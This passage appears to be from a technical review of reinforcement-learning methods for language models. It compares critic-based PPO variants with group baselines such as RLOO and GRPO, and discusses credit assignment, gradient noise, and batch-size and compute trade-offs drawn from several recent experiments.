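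OPPO's benefit over GRPO was greatest for long responses. On MATH-500, accuracy for responses of more than 1,024 tokens was 62.8% with OPPO and 52.0% with GRPO, while for responses of up to 256 tokens the two differed by less than one percentage point.

### Critics that reason before they score

An ordinary critic reads a prefix and outputs a number in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this is too little computation for some judgments. Telling whether a half-finished proof will succeed may require working through several more steps, but a single pass allows only a fixed number of sequential operations. They cite results from complexity theory suggesting that no network of this kind can compute certain value functions. Those results concern specially constructed problems, so they don't prove that ordinary mathematics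 solutions are as hard to judge.

Their experiment is more direct evidence. They froze Qwen3-8B-Base and trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten runs for each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and results varied sharply between runs. When the critics wrote out their reasoning before predicting, their errors were lower at every size and fell as the critics grew.

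In GenAC (generative actor-critic), the critic reads a partial solution, writes an assessment and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. That number divided by 10 is its prediction, $\hat v$. The critic is first trained on examples written by GPT-5, then by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(R-\hat v)^2$.

The prompt also states the policy's size and recent success rate, because the value of a prefix depends on which model will continue it. Even with this information, GPT-5 made poor predictions without further training, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

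Shan and colleagues also tested whether critics could pick the best of several possible next segments of a solution:

| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic beat random choice here, whereas VinePPO's barely did. One possible reason is that the ordinary critic trained on a fixed policy until its error stopped falling, while VinePPO's had to keep up with a policy that changed after every update.

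Better predictions improved the policy only modestly. GenAC averaged 51.90% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 50.39% for VC-PPO, which pretrains an ordinary critic, and 50.22% for GRPO. Almost all the gain over VC-PPO came from two of the six sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. GenAC also did better in repeated runs, but each iteration required about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

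### Critics with access to the answer

The critic's task also becomes easier if it receives information that the policy doesn't. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function, and give it either a reference answer or the other responses to the same problem along with their rewards.

Like any other baseline, a critic given extra information leaves the policy gradient unbiased if that information is independent of the next token given the prefix. The baseline's average over that information is then the same for every possible next token, so its contributions cancel. A reference answer meets this condition because it is fixed before the model writes anything. The critic's prediction errors could still bias the gradient if λ were below 1, so Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1 in the experiments below.

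Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained in four settings, with two or three runs of each method, and the privileged critic led to higher rewards than the ordinary critic in all four. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn and the privileged critic had access to the completed grid. It could check each entry against the grid, whereas the ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to determine whether an entry was right.

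Extra information helped the critic even without a reference answer. In a task of predicting the inputs or outputs of programs, the privileged critic received three other responses and their rewards. It did better than a group-average baseline, which did slightly better than the ordinary critic.

The privileged critics also had higher explained variance in every setting. At λ = 1, the error $R-\hat V$ is the advantage, so higher explained variance means that the advantages varied less. It doesn't show that the critics tracked progress within a response, because a critic can raise explained variance just by better predicting which problems the model will solve. In Sudoku, however, the completed grid lets the critic detect a wrong entry as soon as the policy makes it.

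### Why TPPO's scores rose more than its sign accuracy

TPPO raised average scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points, but it improved the critic's sign accuracy by only about two points in a test with a frozen policy. With the same cross-entropy loss, the ordinary critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50.70% of the time and the TPPO critic 52.71%. When the policy and critic trained together, as they did in the runs that produced the higher scores, the gap was between 3.9 and 6.8 points from the second checkpoint onward.

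Sign accuracy can also understate an improvement because it counts a change of 0.01 the same as a change of 0.9. With 128 continuations at each place, the standard error of an estimated change can be as high as 0.06. The estimated sign of a small change is therefore often noise, and even a perfect critic would appear to get many of these signs wrong. A critic that learned to detect a few large drops could help training considerably while barely raising its sign accuracy.

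*TPPO* also reports that, from the second checkpoint onward, the signs of its advantages agreed with a Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's did. This is weak evidence about the quality of the critic. At λ = 1 the advantage is $R-\hat V$, and TPPO's predictions always lie between 0 and 1, so its advantages are positive in every correct response and negative in every wrong one, however bad the predictions are.

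Such an advantage can disagree with the reference only where the reference is exactly zero, which happens when all 128 continuations have the same outcome as the original response. The measure thus depends mainly on how often the outcome was still undecided. A rough indicator of this is the share of intervals in which the estimated chance of success changed at all. The difference in that share between the two methods closely matches the reported gain:

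| Policy updates | Changed intervals, PPO | Changed intervals, TPPO | Difference (points) | Gain in advantage-sign accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.5% | 69.4% | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 58.7% | 72.5% | 14 | 15 |
| 300 | 53.4% | 68.2% | 15 | 17 |
| 400 | 47.5% | 67.3% | 20 | 20 |
| 500 | 48.6% | 67.6% | 19 | 19 |

Most of this gain therefore seems to reflect a difference between the policies. Under PPO, the outcome was more often settled early in the response, which leaves less to learn from the rest. The PPO policy's choices also lost variety faster, and its gradients were larger. TPPO may have helped by keeping training stable as well as by tracking progress more accurately.

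The critic's loss function matters too. Ordinary PPO improved when the team switched PPO's critic to cross-entropy and restricted its predictions to between 0 and 1. TPPO did better still, but its performance deteriorated early when the team trained its critic with squared error.

The large gains may also reflect a weak baseline. In the coding experiment, ordinary PPO lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on LiveCodeBench from 61.9% to 57.6%, while TPPO raised it to 73.1%. Some of that gap comes from avoiding whatever went wrong in the PPO run. The same pattern appears across three experiments that started from Qwen3-8B-Base:

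| Repair | Score with an ordinary critic (%) | Score with the repair (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPPO | 37.5 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| SP3O | 48.5 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| GenAC | 50.4 | 51.9 | 1.5 |

The comparison can't rank the repairs because the experiments used different training problems, GenAC's average leaves out one of the seven test sets, and its ordinary critic was pretrained. But ordinary PPO in the SP3O experiment scored higher than TPPO did in its own, so a gain of 8.4 points over one PPO run doesn't reliably show how much a better critic would improve a well-tuned PPO run.

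## Giving every token the same advantage

An accurate critic is hard to train, so many developers don't use one. They sample several responses to each prompt, compare each response's reward with the rewards of the others, and give every token in a response the same advantage.

### RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $K$ responses to a prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the other $K-1$:

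$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

Kool and colleagues proposed this estimator in 2019, and *Back to Basics* applied it to training from human feedback. The baseline adds no bias because it is computed from the other responses, which, given the prompt, are independent of the one being scored.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. GRPO subtracts the average of all $K$ rewards, $\bar R$, and divides by their standard deviation, $\sigma_R$:

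$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Suppose the model attempts the four-step algebra problem five times and gets it right twice, which matches its true success rate of 0.4.

| Response | Reward | RLOO | Reward minus group mean | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 1 | +0.75 | +0.6 | +1.22 |
| Three wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.82 |

GRPO's mean includes the response's own reward, which seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. But Venkatraman and colleagues show that this only rescales the advantage. If $b_i$ is the average of the other rewards, the group mean is $\frac1K R_i+\frac{K-1}{K}b_i$, so

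$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

With five responses the factor is 0.8, so an RLOO advantage of 0.75 becomes 0.6. The factor is the same for every response, so it has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate.

If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) points out that such a group produces no update, even though the developer has paid to generate it. This is common on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer.

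### What GRPO's divisions change

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts the balance between prompts. To see how, suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $p$. The gradient of that probability is

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability of correct and wrong responses. In a large group the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it doubles the update for a prompt that the model solves half the time, but multiplies the update by ten for a prompt that it solves 1% or 99% of the time. In effect, GRPO then maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average success rate.

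*DisCO* (2025) argues that even without division by the standard deviation, the factor $p(1-p)$ still biases each prompt's update. But that factor is part of the gradient of the success rate, so removing it would also change the objective. A developer may have good reasons to emphasize hard prompts, but dividing by the standard deviation emphasizes very easy ones just as much.

Dividing by the standard deviation can do more harm when rewards are continuous. If a reward model scores two responses 0.501 and 0.499, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 1 and 0. Wei and colleagues left the division out of their main control experiments for this reason.

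The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. In the example, every wrong response has an advantage of −0.4 before normalization. If one has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000, each token in the longer response gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. Training therefore favors longer responses among the wrong ones and shorter responses among the correct ones.

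Liu and colleagues remove both divisions and call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each method. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on test problems substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. The lengthening of R1-Zero's responses may therefore be partly due to the loss function, as well as to better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, including the one behind *Open-Reasoner-Zero*.

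*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers this bias minor in GRPO because correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update. It also says that high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones, so the effects of correct and wrong responses may not cancel on a set of hard problems. Another remedy, used in DAPO, is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group so that every token counts equally.

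### Why the gradient is right on average

In the successful algebra solution that used the substitution, subtracting the group mean gives every step an advantage of 0.6. The true advantages of the four steps are 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.2. An exact critic at λ = 1 would at least have lowered the estimates for the last two steps to 0.2 each.

The uniform weights still produce the right gradient on average. At step 2, the group mean equals the true value of 0.4, so the weights average to the true advantages, just as return minus value did.

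In step 3, suppose the model tidies the equation in one of two equally good ways, each half the time. After the substitution, both ways lead to success 80% of the time, so both get an average weight of $0.8-0.4=+0.4$, although neither has any advantage over the other. Training pushes both up equally, so the pushes cancel. An irrelevant choice therefore only needs the same average weight as its alternatives, even if that weight isn't zero.

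Giving every token the same advantage makes the gradient noisy. If one parameter sets the log odds between the two ways of tidying, the gradient at step 3 has a variance of 0.06 with the group baseline. An exact critic used as a baseline would lower this only to 0.05, because most of the noise comes from whether the final answer turns out right.

The critic helps much more once the outcome is nearly settled. At a prefix with a 98% chance of success, the group baseline still gives nearly every token a weight of 0.6, while an exact critic would give it 0.02. The average squared weight is about 18 times as large with the group baseline. The VinePPO experiments suggest that many prefixes are like this.

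He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *IAPO* that uniform credit causes verbose reasoning because it treats informative and redundant tokens alike. A small reasoning model and a PhD-level volunteer both solved 20 mathematics problems perfectly, but the model used 1,658 tokens on average and the volunteer used 264. Perfect credit assignment wouldn't necessarily shorten the model's answers, though. If the reward depends only on correctness, a harmless redundant sentence has an advantage of zero, so the true gradient doesn't discourage it.

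### The case for treating a response as one action

*Back to Basics* argues that training from human feedback doesn't need values for partial responses. The reward model scores only complete responses, so the paper treats each one as a single action.

Second, the paper argues that noise is less of a problem for language models than in robotics. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients should vary much less than those of a randomly initialized network. Accepting bias from a critic to reduce this variance would then do more harm than good.

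To test this, the team trained Llama-7B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue (HH) with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with λ and was highest at 1. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

The team then compared three baselines without bootstrapping. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred to a reference response.

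| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | Other responses to the prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of past rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient, λ = 1 | Critic's prediction at each prefix | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |

PPO scored lower than all three. The last two rows give the most informative comparison, in which a critic that estimated a value for every prefix did no better than a single running average that didn't even depend on the prompt. RLOO's lead is harder to interpret because sampling four responses per prompt also reduces noise.

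Length may have influenced the judge. On HH with Llama, RLOO's responses averaged 61 tokens, compared with 39 for the λ = 1 policy gradient. These experiments also can't show whether a better critic would have helped.

### Whether the argument carries over to long reasoning

The argument depends on a strong starting model, which developers of reasoning models often have. Liu and colleagues found that all the base models they tested could find some correct solutions within eight attempts. But when they trained Llama-3.2-3B, which is weak at mathematics, it improved only slightly until they pretrained it further on mathematical text.

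Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had more trouble with Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy on the training problems was about 1%, so about 85% of groups of 16 answers would contain no correct one. The model also soon began to repeat words. Before reinforcement learning, the team had to train it to imitate 10,000 correct solutions from a stronger model.

Reasoning models also concentrate their probability on few tokens. Wang and colleagues measured entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, at over a million token positions in Qwen3-8B's solutions:

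$$H_t=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)$$

About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was almost certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

Giving every token the same advantage becomes a problem in long responses, because the variance of the gradient grows roughly in proportion to length. The HH responses in *Back to Basics* averaged between 16 and 104 tokens, depending on the method. If 20% of tokens are uncertain choices, as with Qwen, a 60-token response would contain about 12 of them and a 10,000-token solution would contain 2,000, all with the same weight.

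If the true gradient stayed the same size, a response 100 times as long would need about 100 times as many samples for the same precision. Wei and colleagues found that the gradient also grew with length in their control tasks, which offset part of the added noise. GRPO still needed larger batches for longer tasks.

*The Optimal Token Baseline* reports that this noise can ruin a training run. With responses of up to 8,192 tokens and groups of 16, Qwen3-8B-Base improved for hundreds of steps under ordinary group baselines, but then its gradients surged and its scores fell.

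The advice to avoid bias from a poor critic therefore still applies to long reasoning, as the experiments with λ = 1 showed, but the claim that noise hardly matters fails there. Group baselines can work for long responses only with enough samples to average out the noise.

### Credit from shared prefixes

Some of this averaging happens within a single group. Suppose three of the five algebra solutions begin with the same sentence, and two of those three are correct. The shared sentence gets weights of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4, which add up to 0.8, the same total as three weights of $\frac23-0.4$. GRPO therefore updates the sentence as if a process reward model had scored it 2/3, the average reward of the solutions that begin with it.

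Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that this equivalence holds for every shared prefix. They assume that tokens are weighted equally, as in DAPO, and that each batch is used for only one update, so clipping has no effect. The average reward of the solutions that share a prefix is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's value, though often from only two or three samples.

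When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in groups of six responses, 99.8% of groups contained a shared prefix, though a group needs only two responses that begin with the same word to count. They also found that shared prefixes covered a growing share of tokens as the reward leveled off, which fits the tendency of policies to produce less varied responses during training. After a response diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens still get the same weight as one another. Methods that branch several continuations from one prefix can extend the credit that comes from shared prefixes further into a response.

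Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in how GRPO treats shared prefixes. If the best response in a group shares its opening with two failures, GRPO may make that opening less likely, with three times the force of a single response. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides the loss at each token by the number of responses that share the prefix up to and including that token. (Here λ labels a set of responses and has nothing to do with GAE.)

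But lowering the probability of such an opening is correct if the current policy usually fails after it. The threefold weight also makes the average correct, because common continuations should count more than rare ones. λ-GRPO weights them equally, so it no longer follows the policy gradient, although it may encourage exploration.

With a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 53.9% on five sets of mathematics problems when trained with GRPO and 57.4% with λ-GRPO. Without the penalty, it averaged 48.4% with GRPO and 55.8% with λ-GRPO. The gap is larger without the penalty, but in that case GRPO had made the model worse than it was before training, when it scored 51.8%. On a small Llama model, λ-GRPO scored 1.6 points higher than GRPO without the penalty and 0.2 points lower with it.

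### A baseline that changes from token to token

*The Optimal Token Baseline* keeps the group but computes a separate baseline at each token position $t$. It averages the group's rewards, giving more weight to responses whose tokens have had large gradients so far:

$$B_t=\frac{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}R_i}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}},\qquad W_t=\sum_{j\le t}w_j$$

Ideally $w_j$ would be the squared size of token $j$'s gradient, but computing that would take a separate backward pass for each token. The team instead uses the gradient with respect to the network's final scores for the possible tokens, which depends only on probabilities that the model has already computed:

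$$w_j=1-2\pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_j)+\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid s_j)^2$$

If the model chooses between two tokens, picking a token that has probability 0.99 gives a $w$ of 0.0002, while picking one that has probability 0.5 gives 0.5. So $W_t$ mostly measures how many uncertain choices the model has made so far in the response.

Suppose a correct response has $W_t=10$ and a wrong one has $W_t=30$. The baseline is then 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. The wrong response has more uncertain choices, and therefore noisier gradients, so its advantage is smaller in magnitude. Because $W_t$ changes from token to token, tokens in the same response get different advantages, but these differences reflect accumulated uncertainty, not whether a token helped.

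The paper compares its small-sample bias to GRPO's, but the two differ slightly. If a response has a share $q$ of the group's total $W_t$, including its own reward in the baseline multiplies its advantage by $1-q$. This factor is the same for every response in GRPO, but here it depends on the response's tokens. A single token late in a long response changes $q$ very little, but the factor still gives some responses more influence than others, especially in small groups.

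In the experiments, the reduction in noise seems to have outweighed any such bias. Qwen3-8B-Base peaked at 37.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 31.4% when trained with GRPO, and at 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 25.3%. Training stayed stable, and groups of four performed about as well as groups of 32 while using 66% fewer tokens. A model that could run Python code over up to five turns scored 41.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 27.6% when trained with GRPO.

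Some of these differences may be due to chance. On AMC 2023, another set of competition problems, GRPO peaked at 80.9% and RLOO at 74.5%, even though their advantages within a group differ only in scale.

### Updating only the uncertain tokens

Another approach is to leave most tokens out of the update. Wang and colleagues noticed that words at high-entropy positions often set the direction of the argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "because", while tokens at low-entropy positions mostly finish words, code or formulas. They trained with DAPO, which excludes groups with identical rewards, and updated the policy only at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy in each batch.

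| Base model | Average score, all tokens | Average score, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

The averages cover six sets of mathematics problems. Training the 8-billion-parameter model only on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on the top 20% again did better than training on all tokens, but Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing because both scores were low.

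It makes sense that the top 20% of tokens suffices, because a token that was almost certain has almost no gradient. That does not explain why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that leaving out the predictable tokens preserves exploration, since the policy's overall entropy stayed higher during training. Responses also became longer, with the largest model's average rising from 5,849 to 7,227 tokens.

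Entropy depends on the prefix and not on the token the model then picks, so selecting positions by entropy doesn't favor one next token over another. But high entropy only indicates that the model had a choice, and that choice may not have affected the outcome. An irrelevant remark can begin at a high-entropy position, and it still gets the same advantage as the decisive step.

### What open-weight developers used in 2026

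Group baselines remained the usual choice for open-weight models in 2026. Wei and colleagues write that since DeepSeek-R1 the open-source community has "largely abandoned critics", citing their memory use, added complexity and unreliable predictions. *RynnBrain* (2026), an open model for robots, used GRPO with groups of only five responses.

GLM-5.2 is a prominent exception. Its developers used a critic with light bootstrapping and one response per prompt. Using one response per prompt helps with long agent tasks, because a group of responses can't produce an update until the slowest has finished. Venkatraman and colleagues note that when training continues during generation, the wait also leaves the other responses further out of date.

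## When a critic is worth its cost

Training with one response per prompt doesn't by itself require a critic. The GLM-5.2 method uses one partly because a single response has no others from the same prompt to compare it with. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline, and training stayed stable for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and for 1,450 on a 30-billion-parameter one. A critic is worth using only if the data it saves outweighs the extra computation needed to run it.

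### What a critic costs

PPO for language models typically keeps the policy, critic, reference model and reward model in memory, as de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Without Critics?*. If a verifier replaces the reward model and there is no penalty for drifting from the reference model, only the policy and critic remain. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes the critic as the same size as the policy, so dropping it in this setup removes one of two equally large models.

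According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a critic adds one forward pass over every sampled response and a backward pass for its own training. In the experiments with privileged critics, Venkatraman and colleagues used two extra machines with eight GPUs each, one to train the critic and one to run it. This raised the total from two machines to four for the reasoning puzzles and from four to six for Sudoku.

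Wei and colleagues put the critic's one-time pretraining at about 0.5 GPU-hours for short mathematics problems and 50 for agents that work in a computer terminal. Generating the agents' responses took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, so a critic that lets the developer sample fewer responses can save more GPU time than it uses.

### Alignment and noise scale

To find out when a critic is worth using, Wei and colleagues compare the directions of gradients. Popular optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore a gradient's size, so an error in size matters little, but squared error still counts it. For example, GRPO's group mean slightly rescales the average gradient, and squared error counts this as bias even though the gradient's average direction is exactly right.

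Two numbers describe each method:

- Alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
- The noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the gradient from a single response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

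$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Averaging $B$ responses leaves noise whose squared length is $\nu/B$ times that of the average gradient. This noise is mostly perpendicular to the average gradient, so it makes the batch gradient longer without bringing it closer to the true direction. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the cosine between the batch gradient and the true direction cannot rise above $c$.

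A critic with λ below 1 usually lowers both $c$ and $\nu$. The table uses invented values: $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$ for GRPO, $c=0.8$ and $\nu=280$ for PPO that relies heavily on its critic, and $c=0.95$ and $\nu=600$ for PPO that relies on it lightly.

| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
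| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

Setting two of these expressions equal gives the batch size at which GRPO catches up:

$$B^*=\frac{q\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the squared ratio of PPO's alignment to GRPO's. With heavy bootstrapping, $q$ is 0.64, so $B^*=(0.64\times1{,}000-280)/0.36=1{,}000$. With light bootstrapping, $B^*$ is about 3,100, and above that GRPO's lead stays small because the two ceilings are close together.

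Wei and colleagues checked the formula on simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ at one large batch size and predicted the cosine at smaller ones. The median error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and 0.015 for Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, but it had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic made both alignment and noise worse, so the formula would favor GRPO at every batch size.

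### Why noise grows with length

Without a baseline, the gradient estimate from one response of $H$ tokens is the reward times the sum of the tokens' gradients, $R\sum_t g_t$. The squared length of that sum has one term for each token and a cross term for each pair. The cross terms average to zero because $g_t$ averages to zero whatever tokens came before it, which is also why a baseline doesn't bias the estimate. *The Optimal Token Baseline* compares the sum to a random walk, whose expected squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps.

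If the expected squared length of each token's gradient is at most $C$, and the reward lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{variance}\le CH,\qquad \nu\le\frac{CH}{\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2}-1$$

If both methods' noise scales grow by the same factor, $B^*$ grows by that factor too. Responses ten times as long could move the crossover in the example from 1,000 to 10,000.

This is only an upper bound, and it doesn't cover group baselines or bootstrapping. In HalfCheetah, the measured variance was about 2% of the bound at 5, 25 and 200 actions, so it grew almost in proportion to episode length. GRPO's noise scale rose 28-fold, from 144 to 4,032, as episodes became 40 times as long.

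### Comparing the methods across batch sizes

Wei and colleagues then carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective but computed advantages differently. PPO used length-adaptive λ, where a smaller α means more bootstrapping, and its critic received privileged information such as reference solutions.

| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
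|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small networks | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens over 64 turns |
| Responses per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training runs per setting | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The agents ran commands on an isolated computer, and hidden tests of its final state determined the reward. The next table gives average scores, in percent, on five sets of mathematics problems and two sets of terminal tasks.

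| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
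| Agents | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Agents | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The best PPO setting beat GRPO by 2.7 and 1.9 points at the two smallest batch sizes in mathematics, and by up to 5.9 points on agent tasks. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO beat PPO with heavy bootstrapping and tied with PPO with lighter bootstrapping. The control tasks followed the same pattern, with GRPO ahead or tied at the largest batch size in 15 of 18 comparisons. PPO won the other three, all in HalfCheetah with light bootstrapping and episodes of 25 or 200 actions.

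The crossover came at larger batch sizes when episodes were longer. In Pendulum with α = 0.1, GRPO led from a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, from 256 when they had 25, and only at 65,536 when they had 200.

The evidence that agent tasks need larger batches than mathematics is weaker. At α = 0.5, PPO's lead disappeared between 256 and 1,024 responses in mathematics and between 512 and 2,048 in agent tasks, so the ranges overlap. The ranges don't overlap at α = 1.5, but the mathematics and agent experiments also differ in model, training data and kind of task.

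Every run in a setting made the same number of updates, so larger batches also meant more data. In mathematics, the total ranged from 3,200 responses at the smallest batch size to 3.3 million at the largest. GRPO's score stopped rising after 1,024 responses per update, so some of the ties may mean that both methods had learned as much as this model could from these problems. That limit wouldn't explain why heavily bootstrapped PPO stayed behind; a lower alignment ceiling fits that result better.

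### A quarter of the GPU-hours

For agents, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 responses per update scored 33.8%, slightly above GRPO's 32.9% with 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run took 91 GPU-hours and the GRPO run 342, nearly four times as many. Pretraining a critic for this one run would bring the PPO total to about 141 GPU-hours, still well under half the GRPO total. These figures leave out the computers in which the agents ran their commands. Including them would add more to the GRPO run because it sampled four times as many attempts.

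At 2,048 responses per update the saving reversed, and GRPO matched both PPO settings with 18% to 29% less computation.

The fourfold saving may overstate the critic's advantage, because Wei and colleagues used the same policy learning rate at every batch size in their language-model runs. A larger batch gives a more reliable gradient and can support larger steps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, using GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model. When they doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the same score. When they also multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt2$, it needed no more than before. A higher learning rate might therefore have let GRPO reach 32.9% in fewer than 342 GPU-hours.

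The agent results also come from a single training run per setting, so their standard errors reflect repeated testing of one trained model, not how much a second training run would differ. On 500 held-out tasks from the training collection, the PPO run with the 5.9-point lead beat GRPO by only 0.8 points (62.3% to 61.5%). PPO with α = 0.5 still led by 5.1 points on those tasks, so PPO's advantage at this batch size is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

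Wei and colleagues tested only one starting model in each language setting and didn't vary the critic's size. A smaller critic would use less compute, but these experiments don't show how much accuracy it would lose.

### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

Most earlier comparisons used one batch size. *VAPO* used 512 responses per update and Hou and colleagues used 128, and both reported that a critic helped. On Wei and colleagues' mathematics problems, heavily bootstrapped PPO scored 2.1 points higher than GRPO with 4 responses per update, but 2.0 points lower with 1,024. A comparison at either batch size alone would have been correct for that size but would not have settled whether critics are useful.

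Whether PPO or GRPO does better can also depend on the task. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, compared them on two grid puzzles, an online shopping task and competition mathematics. PPO did much better on the first three, scoring 31.4% against 15.6% on the puzzle Sokoban, while GRPO was ahead by 0.6 points in mathematics. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that training with a critic that had no large-scale pretraining also did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning and better on agent tasks. It fell well behind early in training, before the critic's predictions became useful.

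In tests outside language modeling, methods with a critic have mostly done better. De Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler baselines on five standard control tasks, with ten random seeds each. PPO with a critic clearly won on all but CartPole, the pole-balancing task, where it often reached the maximum score and then collapsed, perhaps because the team had done little tuning. In HalfCheetah, no method without a critic learned with γ = 1.

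This is weaker evidence about language models than it looks, because the control tasks gave rewards throughout an episode. PPO could use each reward as it arrived, while GRPO added them up and gave every action in the episode the same weight. PPO also updated after every 128 time steps, whereas GRPO had to wait for episodes to finish. De Oliveira and colleagues formed groups from episodes with different random starting states, so the group average was a poorer baseline than the average for several responses to one prompt. They suspect this is why groups of 8 did better than larger ones. Wei and colleagues' control experiments are closer to language-model training, since they moved all the reward to the end of the episode and started all the episodes in a group from the same state.

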